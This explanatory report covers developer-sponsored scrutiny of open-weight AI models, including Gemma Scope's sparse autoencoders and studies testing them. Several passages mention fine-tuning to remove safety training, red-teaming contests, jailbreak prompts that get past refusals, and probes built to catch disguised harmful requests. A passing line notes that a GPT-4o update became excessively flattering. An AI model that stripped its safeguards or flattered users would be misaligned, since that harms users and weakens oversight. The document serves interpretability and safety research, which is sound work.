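# Developer-sponsored programs for outside scrutiny of open-weight AI models

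## What are sponsored scrutiny programs, and what would make their scrutiny independent?

In a sponsored scrutiny program, a company that publishes an AI model gives outsiders money, computing, tools, tests or access so that they will study it. Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI have each started at least one since 2023. The programs concern open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run. Weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts until a model produces useful output. The larger of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models has 117 billion of them, according to the company's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025).

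Open weights are less than open source. For Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, a model is open once its weights are widely available, even if the developer releases nothing else. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, draw the line in the same place, and add that most of the leading models people call "open source" come without their training data or training pipeline. (Their framework is itself partly a developer's work: the safety organisation Concordia AI wrote it with Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open models.)

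Releasing a model's weights is also permanent. In April 2025, outside testers found that an update had made OpenAI's closed model GPT-4o excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm, and OpenAI restored the earlier version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with the larger gpt-oss model, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. OpenAI cannot recall those copies.

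### The many-eyes argument

If a developer cannot take a model back, why would releasing it make anyone safer? The usual answer is that more people can find a system's flaws when the system is public. Spelled out, this many-eyes argument has three steps:

1. Release lets far more people examine the model than the developer could employ.
2. Some of them find flaws that the developer missed or kept quiet about.
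3. Someone repairs those flaws, or warns users, and the model ends up safer than it would have been in private.

Computer security has the longest experience with this reasoning. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) traces the preference for openness to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should stay safe even if the enemy steals the design. By the paper's account, the modern practice is to invite people to look for weaknesses, act on what they report, and publish the findings so that other designers avoid the same mistake. Putting the code online does none of this by itself. The paper repeats a caution from the security writer Bruce Schneier that openness helps only if people actually study the code and developers fix its flaws quickly.

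AI models fit the three steps unevenly. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger et al., 2023) distinguishes discrete bugs, such as an interface glitch or a data leak, from complex safety problems, such as a dangerous ability that appears only after someone has fine-tuned the model (trained it further on new examples). Open weights help most with the complex problems, because finding them takes many people trying many modified versions. But these problems have no clean fix. The source of the fault within the model may be unknown, and a developer that does produce a fix cannot make users install it. Some users will prefer not to, since safety updates often remove something the old version would do.

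So the case for releasing model weights is stronger for finding flaws than for fixing them. Even finding flaws takes people with time, skill and computers, which a download doesn't provide. Tse and colleagues, who generally favour openness, concede that its benefit for oversight "is not automatic".

### What the weights give, and what a sponsor adds

Someone who has downloaded a model can run it on any prompts without a company seeing them or closing the account. They can fine-tune it, for instance to remove its safety training and learn what a hostile user could get from it. They can also read its activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text, and change them to see how the output changes. None of this requires the developer's permission, though a licence may restrict some uses. A downloaded copy also stays as it was, so a second team can repeat an experiment on exactly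 the same model.

Outsiders usually reach a closed model through an API, a connection to the developer's servers that returns the model's output and little else. Some developers also offer fine-tuning this way, but as Seger and colleagues point out, the developer can limit which data customers use and how much training they do. With open weights, outsiders can work on the model without going through the developer. Casper and colleagues cite the release of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as having enabled independent safety research on a system close to the most capable of its day.

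Most of what outsiders still lack is expensive or private. Computing power is the obvious example. The smaller gpt-oss model needs only 16 gigabytes of memory and the larger one fits on a single 80-gigabyte processor, so many university groups could run them. But Tse and colleagues observe that serving and fine-tuning the largest open models takes substantial computing power and expertise. They make the point about attackers, but it applies equally to a graduate student checking a safety claim.

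Training data is harder for outside researchers to get, even with funding. OpenAI describes the gpt-oss data as mostly English text with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge, from which it filtered some harmful material related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Outsiders want to know how much it filtered because the effectiveness of filtering is an open research question. Casper and colleagues report that filtering has significantly reduced some models' knowledge of dangerous biology, while one attempt on gpt-oss was ineffective. They cannot say exactly why the results differ, in part because developers often don't report how much data they removed or how much computing they used to remove it. Researchers cannot simply read that information from the weights.

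Outsiders also lack the results of tests the company chose not to publish and access to the staff who built the model and know its oddities. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al., 2026) accordingly treats shared data, code, evaluation tools and documentation as a benefit beyond the weights.

The sponsor of an open-weight model therefore mostly adds resources, since the release already gave outsiders permission to study the model. The exception is anything only the developer holds, such as an unreleased version or an internal test result. The developer can still refuse to share these, which leaves outsiders in the same position as people studying a closed model.

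### Four kinds of program

The programs fall into four kinds, according to what the sponsor supplies.

- Research tools make it cheaper to look inside a model. On 31 July 2024 Google released Gemma Scope, a collection of networks that break the activations of its Gemma 2 models into more readable parts, as Nanda, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller, Safer, More Transparent*, announced.
- Safety classifiers are separate models that label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe so that an application can block them, and safety benchmarks are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Meta launched Purple Llama with one of each on 7 December 2023, as described in Meta's *Announcing Purple Llama* (2023).
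- Contests pay for flaws. On 5 August 2025 OpenAI announced a $500,000 contest in red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail or misbehave, for the gpt-oss models.
- Grants and access go to selected people, who receive money, computing credits or sight of something unpublished. Before it released gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI had three outside expert groups review its method for testing whether malicious fine-tuning could make the models dangerous, and it says it adopted many of their recommendations.

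Each kind of program constrains outsiders differently. A tool built for Gemma 2 limits its users to that model but lets them ask almost anything about it. A benchmark can run on any company's model, but whoever wrote it has already chosen the question and what counts as a pass. Contest organisers set the rules for winning. A grant can leave the model, the question and the criteria for success open, in which case the sponsor influences the work by choosing who gets the grant.

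### Six questions about independence

Whether a program is independent has no simple yes-or-no answer, as an older project on social media shows. In 2020 Facebook, now Meta, let a group of academics study its influence on that year's US election. The journalist Kurt Wagner (2020) reported that the academics took no money from the company and did not need its approval to publish. One of their leaders, Joshua Tucker, called the refusal of money "crucial to our independence".

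The journalism professor Michael Wagner, the project's official observer, sat through more than 500 hours of its meetings. He gave a more mixed account in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, an interview with Hendrix (2023). The academics had the final say over research design and interpretation, but Meta paid the costs of the study, kept the raw data, and turned down experiments that would have tried out new features. Meta also guided the order of work, and the papers it recommended finishing first were the ones its own researchers thought least likely to show large effects. Wagner acknowledged that this may have been innocent, since those papers were also the quickest to analyse. He judged the research trustworthy but declined to call the project a model for others, because it had "independence by permission".

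Open weights take away much of the permission in that phrase. They do nothing about the choice of topic or the order of work, and those were where Meta's influence was hardest to pin down. A useful test therefore has to ask about each decision separately:

1. Who chooses the model? Outsiders have this choice if they can spend the sponsor's resources on any model, including a competitor's.
2. Who chooses the question? A sponsor that lists the risks it wants studied has also decided which risks its money will not reach.
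3. Who chooses the method? A fixed test, or a required format for submissions, settles much of this in advance.
4. Who judges the result? The judges may be company staff, an invited panel or the reviewers of a journal. Seger and colleagues warn that a developer free to pick its own auditor can pick a "friendly" one, and the same goes for judges.
5. Who decides on publication? Having to wait is different from having to ask. Security researchers commonly report a flaw in private and publish after a delay that leaves time for a fix, as Hall and colleagues describe. If the delay has a fixed end, the decision remains with the researchers.
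6. Who decides what is done about a flaw? The developer controls its next version, and people who run their own copies control those. Weedon (2025), in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals*, asks whether findings from such exercises lead to real changes or "merely documentation".

The list leaves out the question of who pays because sponsorship defines these programs, so the question would not distinguish one from another. Michael Wagner's own criteria sensibly include funding that does not come wholly from the company. But refusing a company's money is easier for some people than for others. Wagner told Hendrix that researchers in many places could not have afforded the rule that the American academics set for themselves.

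### The test applied to an invented program

Suppose a company called Larkfield publishes a model's weights and offers thirty grants of computing credit for research on whether the model gives dangerous medical advice. The credits can be used only for experiments on Larkfield's model. Applicants design their own studies, and Larkfield's staff choose which to fund. Grant holders must show the company their findings 60 days before publication but may then publish what they like. Larkfield promises to read every report.

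Larkfield has chosen the model and the question. The researchers choose the method, but the staff who select applications can favour undemanding designs, and applicants may expect this and propose them. Journal reviewers judge the results. The researchers decide whether to publish, since the 60 days run out whatever Larkfield thinks of the paper. If a researcher finds a flaw, Larkfield decides whether to change its next model and a hospital running a copy decides whether to keep using it, so the researcher controls neither decision.

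Control over method, judging and publication affects whether a finding should be believed, but a sponsor that chooses the model and the question still influences which findings exist. Larkfield could truthfully advertise that it has no veto over publication, which might lead a reader to think the whole program is independent. The researchers' findings on medical advice might well deserve trust, but readers still couldn't learn from them whether the model helps people write fraudulent emails, because nobody received credits to study that.

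### Enabling scrutiny or directing it

One of two plausible accounts of these programs is that they enable scrutiny that would not otherwise happen. Weights are of limited use to a small university group without computing power or tools, and the developer can supply both cheaply. An expensive tool, once built, can serve hundreds of people who could not have built it themselves. After they have the tool, the developer has little control over what they find.

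On the second account, the programs direct what outsiders study by making some models or questions easier to study or better rewarded. This can happen without bad faith, because researchers have limited time and sensibly go where the tools and prizes are. Some of the directing is intentional and public. Meta said it wanted Purple Llama to "create a center of mass for open trust and safety" and to help standardise safety tools, and common standards are clearly useful. But OpenAI's contest asked for novel flaws, and Weedon worries that a search for novelty can draw effort away from known harms that nobody has fixed.

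Both accounts can be true of the same program, which makes them hard to test. For example, outsiders might publish 20 studies a year on one company's model and 80 on all other models. The company then releases a free tool, and the 20 become 60. If the other models still get 80 studies, the tool has added 40 studies. If they now get only 40, the tool has moved 40 studies and added none. The sponsored model's share of the research rises in both cases, from 20% to 43% in the first and to 60% in the second, so a rising share doesn't show whether the tool added research or moved it unless one also knows how the number of studies on other models changed.

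The enabling account gains support if outsiders use a sponsor's resources to reach conclusions that embarrass it, if they pursue questions it never listed, or if people who previously lacked the means begin to publish. The directing account gains support if research topics closely follow the sponsor's list, if researchers neglect known harms outside that list, or if interest drops when the tools or prizes stop. All of these signs need careful interpretation, because a popular model attracts researchers whether or not anyone sponsors them. The most informative comparison would be with an equally popular model whose developer offered outsiders nothing beyond the weights.

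## How does Gemma Scope let outsiders look inside a model?

Anyone who downloads one of Google's Gemma models can read its activations, but the raw numbers are close to meaningless. *Gemma explained* (Ji, 2025) lists the largest Gemma 3 model as having 62 layers, each of which represents a token (a word or part of one) as 5,376 numbers. *Gemma Scope* (2024), Google DeepMind's announcement of the first suite, explains that neurons respond to many unrelated concepts. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks, had hoped that each neuron would stand for a single concept.

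A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much simpler network trained to separate the concepts mixed together in a model's activations. It relies on the assumption that a model can recognise an enormous number of concepts but uses only a few at a time. Google DeepMind's example is that a model will draw on relativity when someone asks about Einstein, but probably not when someone asks about omelettes. If so, each activation might be the sum of a few dozen directions from a dictionary of many thousands. The SAE has to learn a dictionary that fits the activations, without being given a list of concepts to look for.

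### From activation to latents and back

The calculation has four steps.

1. Start with an activation x, a list of n numbers from one point in the model.
2. The encoder multiplies x by a matrix E and adds a bias b. This gives M raw scores, one for each latent in the dictionary, and M is much larger than n.
3. A function called JumpReLU compares each score with that latent's own threshold θ. Scores above the threshold pass through unchanged and all others become zero. The result is the sparse code f, in which most entries are zero.
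4. The decoder multiplies each active latent's strength by that latent's direction, adds up the results and adds a bias c. The total is x̂, a reconstruction of the original activation.

In symbols, with simpler letters than Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, use for the same equations:

f = JumpReLU(Ex + b), where JumpReLU(z) = z if z > θ, and 0 otherwise

x̂ = Df + c

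Loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀

Training adjusts E, D, the biases and the thresholds to minimize the loss, which is the squared reconstruction error plus λ for each active latent. Without the λ term, the SAE could use thousands of latents for every token, and its output would be no easier to read than the activation itself.

Earlier SAEs used a plain ReLU, which sets negative scores to zero and keeps every positive one. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) explains that a latent's score is often slightly positive even when its concept is absent. Lowering all the scores would remove these false alarms, but it would also make the SAE underestimate concepts that are present. A threshold removes the false alarms without changing the high scores.

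The threshold is hard to train, however. Networks learn by adjusting each number in whichever direction lowers the loss, but a tiny change to a threshold usually switches no latent on or off, so the loss stays the same. Rajamanoharan and colleagues noticed that the average loss over many activations does change smoothly, so they estimate its slope from the scores that fall near the threshold.

### A small example

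In an example with invented weights, the activation x = (3, 4) has two numbers and the SAE has three latents. All three thresholds are 0.5, c is zero and λ is 0.1.

| Latent | Encoder weights | Encoder bias | Raw score | After threshold | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, −0.7) | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | (1, 0) |
| 2 | (−1.5, 1) | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | (0, 1) |
| 3 | (0.6, 0.8) | −0.1 | 4.9 | 4.9 | (0.6, 0.8) |

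Latent 3's score, for instance, is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 − 0.1 = 4.9. Only this score is above its threshold, so f = (0, 0, 4.9). The decoder turns this into 4.9 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.94, 3.92), which misses the original by 0.06 and 0.08. The squared error is 0.0036 + 0.0064 = 0.01, and the penalty for one active latent is 0.1, so the loss is 0.11.

With a plain ReLU, latent 1 would have stayed on at 0.2. The reconstruction would have been (3.14, 3.92), with a squared error of 0.026. Adding the penalty of 0.2 for two active latents would have given a loss of 0.226.

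A different encoder could have used latents 1 and 2 at strengths 3 and 4. That rebuilds x exactly but incurs a penalty of 0.2, so training would still favour the slightly inaccurate answer with one latent. If λ were below 0.01, training would favour the exact answer with two. The people who train an SAE choose λ, so the "concepts" it finds depend partly on their choice. Google released several SAEs with different levels of sparsity for each location, so users can choose among those levels.

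### What a researcher does with a latent

An SAE's latents come without names. To work out what one means, researchers look at the text that activates it most. One of Google DeepMind's examples activates on single words inside stock phrases, such as "nail" in "hit the nail on the head", so it apparently relates to idioms.

Researchers can also raise a latent's strength, which adds more of its direction to the activation. The model then continues its calculation from the altered numbers. If strengthening the idiom latent made Gemma write more idioms, that would be better evidence than a list of matching passages, because it would show that the direction affects what the model writes.

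Reconstruction always loses some of the activation. To measure how much this matters, Lieberum and colleagues replaced the model's original activation with the reconstruction and recorded how much worse the model became at predicting the next token. They caution that the field has no agreed measure of a good SAE, and separate tests are needed to find out whether the latents help with practical safety work.

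### The 2024 release

Each layer of a Gemma model has two main parts. An attention step moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each token separately. Both add their output to the residual stream, a running total that passes from layer to layer. Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs on the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of every layer in the Gemma 2 models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. For the 27-billion-parameter model, they trained SAEs only on the residual stream, at three of its 46 layers.

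The main release contains more than 400 SAEs, or more than 2,000 counting versions with different sparsity. Together they have over 30 million latents, many of which probably overlap. Each SAE was trained on between 4 and 16 billion tokens of text. The project used more than 20% of the computing used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Google DeepMind said in its announcement that the project used about 15% of the computing needed to train Gemma 2 9B. The team also saved about 20 pebibytes of activations to disk.

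Lieberum and colleagues said they released Gemma Scope because of the cost of training SAEs. Some older techniques are cheap, such as the linear probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled examples to detect one property. SAEs are expensive and difficult to train, so outside researchers had mostly worked with small models. Several studies of modern models concerned proprietary ones that nobody else could examine, and most covered only one layer, although tracing how a model reaches an answer requires following the calculation through all its layers. The team hoped that "paying this cost once" would save everyone else from repeatedly training SAEs.

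### Gemma Scope 2

Google DeepMind released a successor to Gemma Scope, built for the Gemma 3 models, on 19 December 2025. Gemma 3 comes in five sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and each size has a base version, which continues text, and a chat version, which answers users. The new suite covers every layer of all ten. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) reports that the project stored about 110 petabytes of data, nearly five times the 2024 figure, and trained over one trillion parameters.

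For each of the three places in each layer, users get four SAEs, with two widths (about 16,000 and 262,000 latents) at two levels of sparsity each. According to the team's post *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, four selected layers of every model have a larger choice of SAEs, with up to about a million latents.

The suite also has tools that the first release lacked or offered for only one model. One is the transcoder, which partly shows how the model calculated an activation, while an SAE only describes the activation. A transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input using only a few latents, an approach proposed by Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*. If researchers replace the MLP with the transcoder and hold the attention patterns fixed, the direct effect of one transcoder latent on another becomes linear, so they can calculate how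 much each earlier latent contributed to a later one.

On Gemma 2 2B, Lieberum and colleagues found that transcoders disturbed the model's predictions more than SAEs did at the same sparsity. Earlier work had found the reverse on the much smaller GPT-2, and the team could only list possible reasons for the difference. Gemma Scope 2 includes an improved version, the skip transcoder, which adds a direct path from input to output. This path handles the linear part of the MLP's work, and the latents represent the rest.

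A concept may also be spread over several layers, and separate SAEs will then find fragments or duplicates of it. Crosscoders address this by using one set of latents for several layers. In Google's version, each latent reads from one layer and can write only to that layer and later ones, so it can't reconstruct an earlier activation from later information. Cross-layer transcoders apply the same idea to all of the model's MLPs.

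| Tool | What it reads | What it must reproduce | Gemma 3 coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | Activations at one place | The same activations | Every layer, all ten models |
| Transcoder | The input to one MLP | That MLP's output | Every layer, all ten models |
| Crosscoder | The residual stream at four layers | The residual stream at those layers | Four layers per model |
| Cross-layer transcoder | The inputs to all MLPs | The outputs of all MLPs | 270M and 1B models only |

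The size of multi-layer tools probably explains the last row. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) note in *Gemma Scope 2* that such a tool's parameter count grows with the square of the number of layers, because the decoder needs a connection for every pair of layers. If each layer writes to itself and all later layers, the 26 layers of the 1B model need 351 connections and the 62 layers of the 27B model need 1,953.

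### Matryoshka training and chat versions

In larger dictionaries, a general latent can stop responding to specific cases that have their own latents, a flaw that the Matryoshka method tries to correct. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs of several sizes on a small model of children's stories. In the SAE with 300 latents, a single latent responded to "she", "girl" and female names including "Lily". In the one with 1,000, a new latent responded only to "Lily", and the general latent no longer responded to that name. The loss encourages this because it is lower when one latent is active instead of two. Anyone who used the general latent to find female words would miss "Lily" without knowing it.

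Matryoshka training, named after Russian nesting dolls, divides the dictionary into nested groups. The first group might be the first 2,000 latents, the second the first 16,000, and so on. Each group must reconstruct the activation using only its own latents, and the loss adds up the errors of all the groups. The smallest group has no room for a "Lily" latent, so its general latent must still cover the name. Bussmann and colleagues report that the method slightly reduces reconstruction accuracy. Google DeepMind announced that the technique "resolves certain flaws" in the first suite, though McDougall and colleagues still list as an open problem whether Matryoshka SAEs fix a related flaw, in which one general latent splits into several narrow ones.

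The chat versions matter because refusals, and the jailbreak prompts that get around them, occur in models that talk to users. McDougall and colleagues took user prompts from two public datasets, had the Gemma chat models answer them, and continued training the base SAEs on the resulting activations. This extra training may not have been necessary, since Lieberum and colleagues had found in 2024 that base SAEs preserved the predictions of the 9B chat model almost as well as SAEs made for it. For Gemma 4, the next generation, however, *SAEs for google/gemma-4-E4B-it (layers 7 / 21 / 35)* reports that base SAEs reconstructed the chat model's activations far worse than guessing the average would. Further training on the chat model raised the share of variance they explained to between 81% and 87%.

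### The size of the subsidy

The value of the gift to an outside researcher is easiest to see in a single SAE. Its encoder and decoder each hold one number for every pairing of a latent with an entry in the activation, so it has about 2 × width × activation size parameters (the biases and thresholds add very little). For the 262k width on the 27B model:

2 × 262,144 × 5,376 = 2,818,572,288

One such SAE therefore has about 2.8 billion parameters, more than the smallest Gemma 2 model's nominal 2 billion. For one version of the 27B model, the residual stream alone has 124 SAEs of this width, one at each of two sparsity levels for each of 62 layers. Together they have about 350 billion parameters, 13 times as many as the model itself.

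The training data is a bigger obstacle. At the 2024 standard of 8 billion tokens and 4 bytes per number, the activations for one of these SAEs would fill 172 terabytes. A team could avoid storing them by running the model again for each training run, but Lieberum and colleagues calculated that regenerating activations once typically costs at least ten times as much as storing them for 10 to 100 days. The finished SAE takes up less than 6 gigabytes at 16-bit precision, and Lieberum's team found that using this precision had little effect on results. A researcher who uses the SAE still needs a computer that can run the 27B model.

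Outsiders have used Gemma Scope's largest SAEs. *SAEVerbalizer (2026)*, a method for generating written explanations of latents, relies on 262k-width SAEs from Gemma Scope 2 for models up to 27B. For *BioRefusalAudit (2026)*, a hackathon project on how models refuse dangerous biology requests, the team trained a much smaller SAE for Gemma 2 2B on a graphics card with 4 gigabytes of memory. It had 6,144 latents and about 28 million parameters, a hundredth as many parameters as Google's large SAEs. The team used Gemma Scope instead for its main Gemma 2 results.

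Still, the argument that outsiders could not afford the training is stronger for the full suite than for parts of it. Participants in MATS, a research training program, later used leftover computing money to train Matryoshka SAEs for the residual stream of every layer in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 1B. They report in *a bunch of matryoshka saes* that they did not tune the settings aggressively. Google's contribution was greatest for large models and for studies that needed SAEs at all three places in every layer.

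### Neuronpedia and the terms of use

The website Neuronpedia lets people use Gemma Scope without downloading anything. Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, created it as an open-source platform for exploring models' internals. It holds over five terabytes of activations, explanations and related data, and users can search more than 50 million latents and other directions. Each latent has a page with the passages that activate it most and a box for testing new text. Users can also turn latents up or down to see how some models' replies change, or draw a graph of the latents behind a particular answer.

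The labels on these pages need careful reading because language models write them. One transcoder latent from the 27B chat model has four labels: "oakland", "Oak", "words starting with O", and a longer one about proper nouns and place names. Neuronpedia shows no accuracy score for any of them. They can't all be the right description, and a researcher who read only the first would have a much narrower idea of the latent than one who read the third.

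Neuronpedia lists Anthropic and Open Philanthropy among its supporters, and it hosts tools for models from Alibaba, Meta, OpenAI and Google. Google's files are free to download under a licence that allows reuse with attribution. Nobody has to propose a project or show Google the results, so outsiders decide what to study, how to judge the results and whether to publish. Google chose the models, and it also chose the dictionary for anyone who doesn't train their own SAEs.

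Google has said openly that it wants to attract researchers. It hoped to make Gemma 2 "the best model family for open mechanistic interpretability research", and both technical papers end with lists of problems the team would like others to work on. Some of these problems concern possible weaknesses in the tools. The 2024 list, for example, includes the question of whether SAEs find a model's "true" concepts at all. The lists come with no funding and place no obligation on anyone.

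### What the suite leaves out

Neither release covers Google's closed commercial Gemini models, so an outsider who finds a worrying latent in Gemma cannot check whether Gemini has something similar.

The training data is missing too. The *Gemma Scope 2* download page links to the weights, tutorials, the technical paper and software for reading activations, but not to Gemma's pretraining text or the 110 petabytes of stored data. Google DeepMind's announcement shows a latent that seems to represent online scams and fraudulent emails. A researcher can find out when this latent activates, but can't look up which documents the model learned it from.

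The three larger Gemma 3 sizes accept images, but McDougall and colleagues trained their SAEs on text. Researchers studying images have had to make their own. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026), for example, describes SAEs for the image positions of a small Gemma 4 model. Transcoders also leave attention unexplained. A graph that holds attention fixed can show what the MLPs did with information, but not why the model took it from one word rather than another.

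Google does not appear to have made a Gemma Scope suite for Gemma 4. In August 2026 its documentation page, Google's *Gemma Scope*, offered tools only for Gemma 2 and Gemma 3. In October the only Gemma 4 SAEs in Neuronpedia's list of releases were a set that David Chanin had published in June. Other individuals have made tools for some Gemma 4 models. *gemma-loupe* (shaw, 2026) covers the 35 text layers of the small E2B model, using only English text. Kruger published SAEs for all 60 layers of the 31B model in *60 Layers of Interpretability*, each with 43,008 latents. By the same arithmetic as before, the whole set has about 28 billion parameters, compared with the 350 billion in Google's wide residual-stream SAEs for one version of Gemma 3 27B.

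## What did tests of Gemma Scope's method find, and how did its makers respond?

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) attracted a lot of research because, unlike linear probes, they might reveal things in a model that nobody had thought to look for. In October 2023, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues extracted many readable latents from a one-layer language model in *Towards Monosemanticity*. Within a year, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each trained SAEs on much larger models. Some researchers hoped the method would lead to "enumerative safety", which means listing everything a model represents and checking the list for dangers.

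Nobody knows which concepts a model uses, so researchers could not check an SAE's dictionary against a correct one. They mostly measured how accurately SAEs rebuilt activations and how easily someone could describe the latents. From late 2024, several teams ran a more practical test, comparing SAEs with simpler methods on the same tasks. Gemma Scope made this much easier because its SAEs were already trained.

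### DeepMind's test on harmful requests

The Google DeepMind group that built Gemma Scope published one of these comparisons itself in March 2025. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues wanted to detect harmful requests from users, even when the prompt contained a jailbreak. They expected SAEs to have an advantage because a linear probe can use every number in an activation and so may learn accidental patterns in its training examples, while a probe that uses only a few meaningful latents should have less opportunity to do so.

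The harmful training prompts came from HarmBench, a standard set of dangerous requests, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. The team added jailbreaks to some harmful prompts and made some harmless prompts look dangerous, for example by asking the model only to count the words in a harmful request. The resulting dataset had 4,046 examples for training and 1,014 for validation. Another 3,850 out-of-distribution examples came from different datasets, with jailbreaks and disguises absent from the training data. Performance on these examples matters most in practice, because attackers keep inventing new wording.

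The team scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. A linear probe on layer 20 of the Gemma 2 9B chat model scored 1.0 on the training and validation examples and 0.999 on the out-of-distribution ones. A probe restricted to one SAE latent could not fit the training data. A probe on about 20 latents fitted the training data and handled new examples of the same kind, but it did distinctly worse on the out-of-distribution examples, where the team had expected the SAEs to help.

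One possible cause was how the SAEs had been trained. For the chat model, the team had originally used web text formatted as user messages, with no model replies. Further training on chat data closed only about half the gap to the linear probe. The team then trained linear probes on the SAEs' reconstructions instead of the original activations. Performance fell by about 0.002 on familiar examples but by 0.048 out of distribution, or 0.039 when the SAEs had the extra chat training. The SAEs apparently discarded information that a probe needs for unfamiliar prompts.

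The SAEs did help find faults in the data. One of the latents that best separated the two kinds of prompt seemed to respond to question marks, and the team realised that only Alpaca contained questions. The harmful examples were all instructions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting question marks. The team corrected this and other formatting differences before the main comparison. These fixes probably helped the linear probe too, so the final scores somewhat understate what the SAEs contributed. Outsiders cannot repeat the comparison exactly, because part of the out-of-distribution set came from internal chat data.

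### Probing and unlearning

Smith and colleagues wrote that their probing results alone would not have made them change direction. They also relied on three other studies, which covered probing, unlearning and steering and all used Gemma Scope for at least some experiments.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether adding SAE probes to five standard methods improved performance on 113 datasets, with tasks such as recognising front-page headlines or ungrammatical sentences. For each dataset, they picked the method that did best on validation data, then scored it on fresh examples. On Gemma 2 9B with ample data, they picked an SAE probe for 14 datasets, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered average performance. SAE probes also did not meaningfully improve average performance when training data was scarce, unbalanced or partly mislabelled.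 The team repeated its core experiments on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, using SAEs from a different suite.

The same study shows how a weak comparison can make a method look better than it is. When every probe read only the last token of the prompt, SAE probes beat ordinary probes on 2.2% of datasets. That figure rose to 19.6% when SAE probes could use all the tokens but ordinary probes still read only the last one. It fell to 8.7% when ordinary probes could use all the tokens too.

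In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried to suppress a model's knowledge of dangerous biology. They tested this knowledge with multiple-choice questions, keeping only those the model answered correctly in all 24 orderings of the options, to exclude lucky guesses. They used a Gemma Scope SAE for Gemma 2 2B and trained their own for the older Gemma 2B. They chose latents that were often active on text about biological weapons and rarely active on Wikipedia text. Whenever one of these latents activated, they set it to a fixed negative value.

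With 10 to 20 latents, Gemma 2 2B lost a significant share of its correct answers. Farrell and colleagues found that an existing fine-tuning method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, achieved similar unlearning with less damage to the model's answers to unrelated multiple-choice questions, though the SAE method seemed to do less damage to the model's predictions of ordinary web text. A later paper, *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025), defends a conditional version of the technique.

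### Steering

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for detecting concepts and for steering, which means altering a model's activations to change what it writes. It used 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma Scope latents at each of four places, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B. A language model rated each steered answer from 0 to 2 on whether it contained the concept, whether it followed the user's instruction and whether it read fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer that gets zero on any of them gets zero overall.

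| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | Not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE latent chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Prompting, which just tells the model to include the concept, scored more than five times as high as strengthening the matching latent. Even difference in means did better than the SAEs on both tasks. That method subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it.

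The two SAE rows differ in how Wu and colleagues chose latents. When they used labelled examples instead of Neuronpedia labels to find the best latent, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. Much of the failure at detection therefore came from poor labels, and the dictionary often contained a usable latent. But choosing latents this way did not improve steering.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, thought a different way of labelling latents might help with steering too. They matched latents in Gemma 2 9B to the tags that users put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and kept only the strongest matches. On several of the site's forums, steering with these latents came close to the LoRA score from AxBench, though prompting still did better. The comparison favours SAEs somewhat, because it uses only latents that already matched a topic well and simpler labels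 that also raised the scores for prompting. LoRA might have improved on the same topics, but they took its score from the original study. Their result is good evidence that some Gemma Scope latents steer well, but it doesn't mean that a researcher will find a latent for a particular concept.

### SAEs with random parts

The studies discussed so far tested whether SAEs are useful. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether the usual quality measures can show that an SAE has learned the right components. They trained their own SAEs instead of testing Gemma Scope directly, but they included its JumpReLU design and used Gemma 2 2B for most of their work on real models.

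They began with artificial data, for which they knew the correct answer. Each activation had 100 numbers and was the sum of about 20 directions out of 3,200, some much more common than others. Every SAE had the correct dictionary size and the correct average number of active latents. Three of the four designs, including JumpReLU and Matryoshka, explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, which allows a fixed number of latents for each activation, recovered 43% of the true directions, and 99.9% in an easier version where all directions were equally common. These results show that an SAE can reconstruct activations well without finding the right components, though not every design failed this way.

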